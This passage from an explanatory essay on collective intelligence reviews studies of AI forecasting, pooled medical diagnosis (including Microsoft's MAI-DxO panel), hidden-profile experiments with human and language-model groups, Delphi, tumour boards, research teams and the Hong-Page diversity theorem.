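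Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company argues that an AI that follows market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. Its example is a question about the US Federal Reserve, on which superforecasters rightly left their forecasts unchanged because the Fed had given no signal. It also reports that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. The company also says that Metaculus's professionals lead the bots "by a large margin", which fits the 2025 rounds but neither round of 2026.

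An AI forecaster can bring some of each specialist's knowledge to every question, without anyone having to route the question to the right expert. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A human team would probably need a different specialist for each. A language model can also work much faster than a person, and De Neufville estimates that one can do a week of his research in half an hour.

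These contests mostly ask whether a particular event will happen by a particular date. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI now equals or beats the best people at such questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast might estimate how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Someone choosing between two policies needs this kind of forecast most, but it is harder to score because only one of the two scenarios happens.

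## Pooled medical diagnosis

Medical diagnoses are easier to score than conditional forecasts. A biopsy, an operation or a few years of follow-up usually shows what was wrong with a patient, and researchers can then score the answers of any number of doctors who saw the same scan or read the same notes. Medicine is also divided into specialities, so researchers can compare a pool of doctors with specialists in the relevant field as well as with the pool's best member.

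### Radiologists reading the same mammograms

A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The detection rate is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and the false-alarm rate is the same share among women without cancer. A radiologist who becomes more cautious and recalls more women will usually raise both rates.

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested whether pooling could improve both rates at once. They had 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists, each working independently, and they knew which women had cancer. They drew groups of up to 15 radiologists at random and applied three rules to the answers already on record:

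- *Majority:* recall the woman if more than half of the group would.
- *Quorum:* recall her if the share of the group in favour reaches a threshold, halfway between the group's average detection rate and its average false-alarm rate.
- *Weighted quorum:* do the same, but give each radiologist's vote the log-odds weight described earlier.

The second and third rules depend on how accurate the radiologists are, so Wolf and colleagues measured their accuracy on half of the mammograms and tested the rules on the other half. They repeated this procedure 2,500 times for each group size.

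All three rules increased cancer detection and reduced false alarms, with gains levelling off at about nine readers. On average, the groups also beat their own most accurate member, which meets the strong standard. The weighted quorum did slightly better than the plain quorum, which did slightly better than the majority. The differences were small partly because the rules often coincide. A typical radiologist in the study had a detection rate of 76.2% and a false-alarm rate of 33.6%, which puts the quorum threshold at about 55%. In a group of five or nine, this threshold is the same as a majority.

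Lowering the threshold catches more cancers, and raising it avoids more false alarms. Wolf and colleagues tuned it for each purpose in groups of five. The last row of the table, calculated with the formula for majority votes, shows what a majority of five would achieve if the radiologists were equally good and erred independently.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 76.2% | 33.6% |
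| Five, tuned to find more cancers | 86.1% | about the same |
| Five, tuned to avoid false alarms | about the same | 22.6% |
| Five independent radiologists (calculated) | 90.9% | 21.4% |

The real groups could either raise detection by roughly ten percentage points or cut false alarms by about eleven. Readers whose errors were independent would have gained more than that on both at once. The real groups probably gained less because some tumours are hard for anyone to see and some harmless shadows look suspicious to everyone.

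Whether this is worth four extra readings depends on how rare the disease is. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. Groups of five would catch about one extra case for every 2,000 women if tuned to find more cancers, or spare about 109 of every 1,000 women an unnecessary recall if tuned to avoid false alarms. The second figure is too optimistic for ordinary screening, where American radiologists recall only about 100 of every 1,000 women. Wolf and colleagues suggest saving time by having two radiologists read each mammogram first and a larger group vote only when the two disagree.

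### When one doctor is much better than the rest

Wolf's groups beat their best member on average, but a particular group may not. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues studied when a group does in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. A group beat its best doctor only when its members were about equally accurate. This held for different group sizes and pooling rules, and whether the best doctor was strong or weak.

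This fits the earlier result for majority votes among voters of unequal ability. A hospital that wants more accurate diagnoses than its best radiologist can give should therefore group people of similar ability, which requires keeping records of how often each person is right.

Pooling can still help when members have different training. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) pooled readings by chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists. Thirteen of them had read 300 X-rays of the lower spine, and 14 had read 100 magnetic resonance scans. Pooling made the readings more accurate.

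### Ranked lists from nine doctors

Most diagnosis involves choosing among many possible diseases. A doctor who sees a breathless patient has dozens to consider and usually keeps a ranked list of them, called a differential diagnosis. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues pooled such lists from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students write up cases from their own practice for others to solve.

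Their rule gives a diagnosis one point for each doctor who ranks it first, half a point for each who ranks it second, a third of a point for each who ranks it third, and so on. The diagnoses with the most points form the group's list. Here are three invented doctors with the same breathless patient:

| | First choice (1 point) | Second choice (1/2) | Third choice (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism | Heart failure |
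| Doctor B | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism | Asthma |
| Doctor C | Pericarditis | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia |

Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, gets 1.5 points. Pneumonia and heart failure get 1.33 each. So the group's first choice is a disease that no member ranked first, which couldn't have happened if the doctors had voted only for their favourites.

Barnett and colleagues used 1,572 cases, with ten people's answers to each. An answer counted as correct if any of its top three diagnoses matched the case author's. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, groups of two about 75%, groups of five about 80% and groups of nine 85.6%. Pooling helped with every common symptom they examined. The gain from using nine people instead of one ranged from 17 percentage points for abdominal pain to 30 for fever.

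Only about a fifth of the 2,069 participants were fully qualified senior doctors, and the rest were students or doctors still in training. Removing the senior doctors from the groups of nine lowered accuracy only to 82.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Individually, the senior doctors did no better than the trainees (63.9% against 65.5%).

These results meet the weak standard, since Barnett and colleagues compared the groups with an average individual. Finding the best individual would have been difficult, because more than a third of the participants had solved only one case.

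Counting the top three diagnoses also makes everyone look more accurate. Groups of nine scored 70.3% when only their first choice counted and 89.6% when their top five counted. Counting three may also favour groups, because a person who lists one disease has one chance to be right, whereas a pooled list nearly always has three entries. But the extra entries can't fully explain the groups' advantage, because nine people still beat one by 19.7 points when Barnett and colleagues took one diagnosis from each person and one from the group.

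A person also had to decide whether each answer matched the case author's diagnosis, and two reviewers didn't always agree on what counted as the same disease. In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (2023), Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues used software to match the answers with a standard dictionary of medical terms. On 1,333 cases from the same website, accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten, so the gain doesn't depend on human marking.

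### Why non-specialists beat the specialist

For 166 cases, Barnett and colleagues compared an answer from a specialist in the right field, such as a cardiologist for a heart case, with the pooled answers of people from other fields.

| Who answered | Correct diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|
| One person from another field | 63.9% |
| One matched specialist | 66.3% |
| Two people from other fields | 77.7% |
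| Nine people from other fields | 85.5% |

This doesn't show that hospitals could replace specialists with groups of non-specialists, because the specialists here were only 2.4 points better than an outsider, well within the margin of error. Sending a case to the right specialist therefore gained almost nothing, while adding a second outsider gained nearly 14 points. In the earlier example with invented numbers, specialists had a 20-point advantage and routing beat a vote. Here, a specialist would have needed to be right more than 85.5% of the time to beat nine outsiders.

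Specialists probably have a larger advantage than the study found. Participants stated their own speciality, and some of the 54 specialists may still have been in training. The website also assigned cases to specialities using both the true diagnosis and the diagnoses that participants commonly suggested. A lung disease that many people mistook for a heart disease could therefore count as a cardiology case, even though a cardiologist has no special advantage in diagnosing it.

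Teaching cases also leave out much of a specialist's work. The case writer has already examined the patient, ordered the tests and picked out the findings that matter. A cardiologist may be better than other doctors mainly at hearing a faint murmur or knowing which scan to order, and a written case tests neither skill.

The study also didn't pool the specialists' diagnoses with each other. Nine cardiologists might be much more accurate than nine non-cardiologists on heart cases, but there were too few specialists to test this. The study shows that several pooled opinions can be more accurate than one slightly better opinion, but not whether this holds when the specialist is much better.

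### General practice

In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024), Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues used cases in which doctors had to ask for information. In one experiment, 260 British general practitioners (GPs) worked through nine written cases. In another, 30 GPs each saw 12 actors playing patients. The researchers then simulated groups of three to nine doctors and compared three ways of choosing a diagnosis: taking the most common one, the most confident doctor's or the most experienced doctor's.

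Choosing the most common diagnosis worked best in every comparison. Following the most confident doctor helped a little with the written cases but not with the actors, because confidence was unrelated to accuracy there. Following the most experienced doctor lowered accuracy, since GPs with more years in practice were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

The most common diagnosis was not always a good choice either. Without computer help, GPs were right 63% of the time on the written cases but only 48% of the time with the actors. Pooling raised accuracy on eight of the nine cases in the first experiment but lowered it on five of the 12 in the second.

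A pooled diagnosis can be right even when most of the doctors are wrong, because their wrong answers may be split among many diagnoses. Suppose 40% of GPs recognise a disease and no more than 20% agree on any one wrong diagnosis. A large group will almost always choose correctly. If 50% of the GPs make the same wrong diagnosis, a large group will almost always be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found that pooling worked best when the GPs who were wrong disagreed with each other.

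They also tested software that showed GPs a list of possible diagnoses at the start of a consultation. It raised individual accuracy to 69% on the written cases and 57% with the actors. On the written cases, pooling three GPs helped about as much as the software, and pooling more helped further. With the actors, the software helped more than pooling. Using both worked best in each experiment, perhaps because the list led doctors to consider diseases they would all otherwise have overlooked.

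Evidence on pooled diagnosis is still thin outside radiology and pathology. In *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019) searched for studies that combined medical opinions on diagnosis, treatment or prognosis, excluding those about reading images. They found 15, with methods too varied to compare easily, and in eight of them the doctors talked to each other instead of answering separately. In the mammogram, teaching-case and GP studies, each doctor answered alone and researchers combined the answers by computer afterwards. None of these studies measured whether pooling made patients healthier, or what it would cost to use five doctors instead of one.

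### Microsoft's simulated panel

In MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system tested on cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, a single language model plays all five doctors on a panel, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with their probabilities, and updates it after each finding. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish those diseases. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

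The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it specifically. If the panel orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because a missing result would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. A third model scores the final diagnosis out of five. A score of four or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be much the same.

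The 2025 results show how much the panel added when the model behind it was OpenAI's o3:

| | Accuracy | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, set to save money | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with the panel, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In its cheaper setting, the panel raised accuracy by only 1.3 points but cut the cost by more than two thirds. The more accurate setting, which also combined the answers of several panels, gained about seven points. Most of the lead over physicians came from o3 itself. Across models from several companies the average gain was 11 points, so some weaker models must have gained more than o3 did. The panel is useful, but all five doctors have the same model's knowledge and probably most of its blind spots, as one would expect from the experiments with copies of one model.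 Pooling experts who know different things is therefore a different method.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 people were too few to support broad conclusions. Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* in October 2026 and announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). In the new version, some physicians could use reference materials.

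| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the system's accuracy depends heavily on the underlying model, and that the panel itself adds little on emergency cases.

Access to references raised the physicians' score on the hard cases by more than half, so the test conditions matter. The new study addresses the complaint about textbooks but not the one about colleagues. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians and left out specialist teams. The physicians were generalists, as in 2025. MAI-DxO has therefore far outscored the average generalist, but nobody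 has tested it on these cases against a matched specialist or even a pool of the same generalists. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

### Groups of doctors and language models

A pool might gain from including both doctors and AI, even if AI alone outscores most doctors. Letting a doctor consult the AI is the obvious way to combine them, but doctors don't always use its advice well. In 2025 Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google tested a medical language model on 302 journal cases, counting an answer as correct if the disease was anywhere in a list of ten. Doctors using search engines and other ordinary resources were right 44.4% of the time, compared with 51.7% for doctors who also had the model. The model alone scored 59.1%, so the doctors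 must have rejected or overlooked many of its correct suggestions.

Pooling separate answers avoids that problem. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with the answers of five language models on 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project. Groups that included both doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. The doctors and models tended to make different kinds of mistakes, and doctors often recognised a disease that the models had missed.

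Those models are now old, and the stronger an AI becomes, the harder it is for doctors to improve on it. Suppose an AI is right with probability b and two doctors are each right with probability q, all independently. The group takes the most common diagnosis and follows the AI if all three differ. As in a majority vote with unequal voters, the doctors help if they correct the AI more often than they wrongly overrule it. If s is the chance that two mistaken doctors name the same wrong disease, that means:

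(1 − b)q² > b(1 − q)²s

On a yes-or-no question s is 1, because there is only one wrong answer. With many possible diseases s is smaller, so doctors who are less accurate than the AI can help it more easily.

With Microsoft's figures for the emergency cases (b = 80%, q = 47%), adding two generalists would help if s were below about 20%. For the very hard cases (b = 83%, q = 36%), s would have to be below about 6%. The true limits are likely to be even lower, since a case the AI gets wrong is probably harder than average for doctors too. The same symptom often misleads many doctors, so on hard cases a simple vote with two generalists would probably be less accurate than the AI alone. Giving the AI's vote more weight would prevent most of this loss, but the generalists would then seldom change its diagnosis.

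## Teams that must combine different specialities

A vote among doctors and an AI can succeed only if at least one of them has thought of the right diagnosis. On some questions, nobody has thought of the right answer because it depends on facts that different people hold, and each fact alone suggests a wrong answer.

Suppose a patient has lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. A skin specialist has seen a rash on the patient's face, a joint specialist has seen swollen fingers, and a kidney specialist has found protein in the urine. In this invented clinic, 1 patient in 100 has lupus. Each sign appears in 60% of patients with lupus and in 10% of the others, independently of the other two signs. Each sign therefore multiplies the odds of lupus by six:

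| Signs known | Odds of lupus | Probability of lupus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 6 to 99 | 5.7% |
| Two | 36 to 99 | 26.7% |
| All three | 216 to 99 | 68.6% |

Each of the three specialists knows of only one sign of lupus in the patient and reasonably concludes that the patient probably doesn't have it. If they vote, all three vote against lupus, and routing the case to any one of them also fails. Anyone who knew all three signs would think lupus more likely than not.

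Extremizing could work here. If the specialists each state 5.7%, and an analyst knows the base rate and that their evidence is independent, the log-odds formula gives exactly 68.6%. But it works only because each sign counts for the same amount whatever the other signs are. Other clues matter only in combination. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses an evacuation problem in which one person knows that a river is just below the level of a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts mean that the bridge will flood. The people who hold such clues have to share them, as in the earlier example of the treaty and the two ministers' votes.

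### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. The facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the facts only one person knows reveal the right one. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each person therefore has two facts for guilt and one for innocence, and says "guilty". Giving more weight to the most confident person doesn't help. If they share everything they know, they have three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

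*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the first experiment of this kind. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. Each of these groups still had every fact between them, and the researchers warned everyone that other members might know things they didn't.

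Of the 18 groups whose members had read all the information, 83% chose A, the right answer. Only 18% of the 38 groups whose information was split among members did so. In most of those 38 groups, every member had read a flattering description of B, and discussion raised support for B from 61% to 75%. The seven split-information groups that chose A all happened to start with at least two members who favoured it.

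In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only one person knew, a difference of about two standard deviations. They were also eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* also cites this result. If "eight times" refers to odds, as it often does in a meta-analysis, then about a third of groups with split information would solve a problem that 80% of fully informed groups solve.

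These figures don't show how often real teams go wrong, because researchers design hidden profiles so that the shared facts mislead. When the shared facts favour the best option, a group can choose well without much discussion. In addition, most participants were students who had just read the facts, whereas specialists usually know which findings in their own field matter.

But doctors make the same mistake. Radcliffe and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of medical decisions, including three in which team members were given different information about a case. Caryn Christensen and colleagues published one of the three in 2000. In it, 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern and a medical student, discussed simulated patients. The teams talked more about findings that all their members had seen, and they made more errors when the diagnosis depended on findings that only one member had.

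### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Part of the explanation is chance. Suppose each member of a group of four mentions any given fact they know with probability 30%. A fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know comes up unless all of them leave it out, which gives:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

Specialists can fail to share essential clues even when nobody is selfish or careless. The problem is worse when the answer requires every clue. If each specialist mentions their one essential clue 70% of the time, all the clues are shared in 34% of three-person groups (0.7³) but in only 8% of seven-person groups (0.7⁷).

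People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, almost everyone starts out preferring a wrong option, so they mention facts that support it. Some groups hardly discuss the facts. In a later experiment, one group compared preferences, found that everyone agreed, and decided without mentioning any information.

A team may still reach the wrong decision after its members share all their facts. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* reports that people often keep a mistaken first preference even when no group is there to influence them.

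Repeating shared facts does little direct harm, but it takes up time. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing facts they all knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that just one member knew.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups and found that sharing facts only one member knew had a correlation of 0.50 with team performance, compared with 0.32 for general openness. The link was weaker, at 0.21, when researchers measured performance by objective results such as profits. Teams also shared more when their members were alike or could each have reached the right answer alone. Teams with the most to gain from sharing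 information, such as panels of different specialists, may therefore share the least.

### Which remedies work

Teams decide better when their members disagree at the start. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates, and varied which candidate each member preferred before the group met.

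| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. The benefit came mainly from this fuller discussion. Stasser and Titus had earlier tried to create disagreement by leading half of each group to favour B and half to favour C, but it didn't help. Their method only partly controlled what people preferred, so the later experiment is the better test. About three quarters of the groups still failed when members disagreed but none had started with the right answer. The three specialists in the lupus case are in this situation.

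A group whose members all agree can ask someone to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who wrote down and organised all the facts about each option were more likely to identify the best and worst options.

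Believing that the problem has a right answer may also help a team. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave students a murder mystery and told some groups that they had enough evidence to solve it and others that they didn't. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams generally share more information when a task has a provable answer, and also when the discussion is structured. A medical diagnosis usually has a provable answer, while a choice between two policies often doesn't.

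### AI agents with split information

Language models have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 65 hidden-profile problems and gave them to groups of AI agents, usually four copies of one model that each knew different facts and could send each other messages. Across 15 models, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. On three of the problems, Li and colleagues also tested groups of people:

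| | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Split information, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Split information, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the information, no discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 problems, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and seldom solved when the facts were split among them. This selection explains the low scores before discussion, but not the agents' failure to recover through discussion. Discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, as one would expect if each extra member holds another clue that may never be mentioned.

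The agents could combine the facts once they had them. On 18 of the problems, GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time after ordinary discussion, and 92.6% of the time when the researchers made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. Agents were right 80% of the time under a less demanding rule. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then the agents summed up the evidence and voted.

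Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, let a program run the discussion. After each message, every agent gives a probability for each option. The program checks how much the agents disagree and whether the last message added anything new. It then chooses which agent speaks next and whether to ask it to challenge the favourite option, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. Across 12 models, average accuracy was 26% when the agents took turns and 83% when the program ran the discussion. Fixed rules ran the discussion slightly better than a language model did. Calling on agents that had said little was the most useful step.

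The steered groups beat single agents that had all the facts by 13 points on average, probably because the single agents had to process everything at once and answer without discussion. The comparison may not be quite fair, because nearly all the steered groups' scores are exact multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they faced only 45 of the 65 problems, but the gain is too large for that to explain. The problem persists in newer models. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, from 2026, scored 95% with all the facts but 43% when its agents took turns.

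Making every agent state every fact is practical when each has only a handful. A cardiologist knows many thousands of facts and can't recite them all, so a team of human specialists depends more on someone asking the right question.

### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

Some groups may be better at discussion than others. In 2010 Anita Woolley, Thomas Malone and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor explained about 43% of the variation in their scores, much as general intelligence does for individuals. This factor was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher when members took turns speaking more evenly and were better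 at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got very different results in 2017 from three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no difference. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor in group performance. Christoph Riedl, Woolley, Malone and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups that again found a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its score on that factor better than its members' individual skill did.

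The later analysis has much more data, but two of its authors first proposed the idea, and the disagreement about individual intelligence remains. In these tests, everyone in a group also mostly gets the same information, so a medical team could score well and still miss a clue that only its kidney specialist has.

### Delphi and small debates

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces open discussion with written rounds. Experts send in anonymous estimates, a coordinator returns a summary, and the experts revise their answers. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the average or median. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a senior person to dominate.

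In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion in five studies and less accurate in one. They found no consistent evidence that it was more accurate than other structured methods.

If the three specialists in the lupus case learned from the summary only that their colleagues also put the chance of lupus at about 6%, they would probably feel reassured that the patient didn't have it. They could find the right answer only if the summary gave each specialist's reasons, including the rash, the swollen fingers and the protein.

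Another method lets people talk in small groups and then averages the groups' answers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tried this in 2018 with more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires, using questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Discussion let members correct each other's wild guesses, and keeping the groups apart stopped one group's mistake from spreading to the rest. Nobody has shown that this works as well for specialists who each have different information, since they would all need to be in the same small group.

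### Cancer boards

At hospital tumour boards, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists review a cancer patient's scans and test results together and agree on a treatment plan.

Tumor board meetings often change decisions. Brindha Pillay and colleagues reviewed 27 studies in 2016 and found that between 4% and 45% of patients had their diagnostic reports changed after a meeting. Patients discussed at a meeting were also more likely to have complete tests before surgery. A change shows that the meeting had an effect, but it may not show that the new decision was right, because studies often treat the board's own conclusion as the standard.

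The evidence that patients live longer is much weaker, and Pillay and colleagues called it limited. In 2013 Nancy Keating and colleagues compared 138 hospitals for American military veterans, with and without cancer boards, on 27 measures of treatment and survival. After they allowed for the number of measures tested, only one still had a clear link to cancer boards, and several of the weaker links went in the wrong direction. But specialists may say little at some hospitals' meetings, so the study tested the effect of having a board more than the effect of having one that works well.

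The most encouraging result comes from Glasgow, which introduced team care for breast cancer in 1995. Eileen Kesson and colleagues studied 13,722 women in the west of Scotland. Before the change, deaths from breast cancer were 11% higher in Glasgow than in neighbouring areas, and afterwards they were 18% lower. Comparing the two periods accounts for any lasting difference between the areas. But Glasgow also adopted treatment guidelines and moved operations to specialist surgeons, so those changes could explain some of the gain.

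### Research teams

Science has moved steadily towards teamwork. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers at the start of that period and 2.1 times as many at the end.

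Jones argues that growing knowledge forces this change. Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, so people must either study longer or learn a narrower field, and narrow specialists need partners. His data on inventors fit this account. Over time, inventors got their first patent later in life, became less likely to switch fields and worked in larger teams. Other causes probably contributed, including cheaper communication, costly shared equipment and looser rules about who counts as an author.

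Teams may also be better at joining distant fields. In 2013 Uzzi, Jones and colleagues examined which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. Papers that drew mostly on familiar combinations but included a few very unusual ones had the best chance of being among the most cited 5%, about twice that of the average paper. Teams were 38% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar ones.

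Citations are weak evidence of better judgment, though, because they measure attention, and a paper with six authors has six sets of colleagues who may notice it. Excluding self-citations reduces the advantage of teams only modestly, but citations from the authors' friends still count. Teams also tend to have more money and may choose more promising projects. And three people who together write a paper with twice the usual citations might have received more citations in total by writing one paper each.

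A highly cited paper can also be wrong. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that studies that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. A direct test of judgment would give teams and single researchers the same questions and score their answers, as forecasting tournaments do. Citation studies can't make this comparison because each paper covers a different question.

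### When diversity beats ability

The best-known theoretical case for mixed teams comes from the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In 2004 they proved that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers beats a group made up of the best ones. Here is a small invented example. Four designs for a machine are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and each engineer can improve some designs but gets stuck on others. The table shows the value each reaches from each starting design:

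| Starting design | Ann | Bob | Cal | Bob and Cal together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.00 |

Ann is the best engineer, but a team of people who think exactly like her would still get stuck at design 3. Bob and Cal are both weaker engineers, yet by taking turns they always reach the best design, because each can improve the designs where the other gets stuck.

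Hong and Page's theorem needs several assumptions:

- Everyone agrees on which solutions are better, and nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- No single person always finds the best solution.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, someone in the population can improve it.
- One type of person is better on average than every other type.

They then imagine choosing the top performers from a pool so large that it contains many copies of the best type. The top group then consists entirely of copies and gets stuck wherever one copy would. For each sticking point, a large enough random group almost certainly includes someone who can get past it.

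In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson published a sharp criticism of Hong and Page's theorem. She found a gap in their statement of it, which an extra condition repairs. Her main objection was that the repaired theorem is trivial, because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. If somebody can always improve on a solution that isn't the best, then obviously a group that includes all those people will reach the best one, and a group of identical people who sometimes fail will also sometimes fail.

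Hong and Page ran a simulation in which solvers searched for high values around a ring of 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100. A group of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged about 94.5, compared with 92.6 for a group of the ten best. Thompson argued that the random group succeeded because of randomness, not diversity in the ordinary sense.

Page replied that a simple proof can still be useful if it shows when diversity helps. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer answered the point about randomness by showing that groups chosen for their diversity also did well in the simulation. But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found the same year that the result depends on the problem. On a ring of random numbers, being best at one problem does little to predict who will be best at the next, so the "best" solvers have hardly any lasting expertise. When they made neighbouring values more alike,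 so that skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of the best solvers could beat random ones.

Thompson is right that the theorem can't show that diverse groups usually beat able ones. In most real fields skill carries over, so it makes sense to choose able people who get stuck in different places, much as with averaging.

The first assumption is also very favourable to groups. In the model, whenever one person finds an improvement, everyone sees it, recognises it and builds on it. In the hidden-profile experiments, most groups did not do this, even though they had all the facts they needed.

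## How a model trained on many experts can outperform each of them

Teams often fail because their members don't tell each other what they know. A language model avoids this problem by learning from what surgeons, lawyers, chess players and millions of other people have written down. Most of its knowledge comes from imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what people wrote or did, without scoring it on results. Under some conditions, a model trained this way can outperform even the best of the people it imitates.

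### How predicting text pools its authors

During training, a language model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is largest when the model confidently predicts the wrong word.

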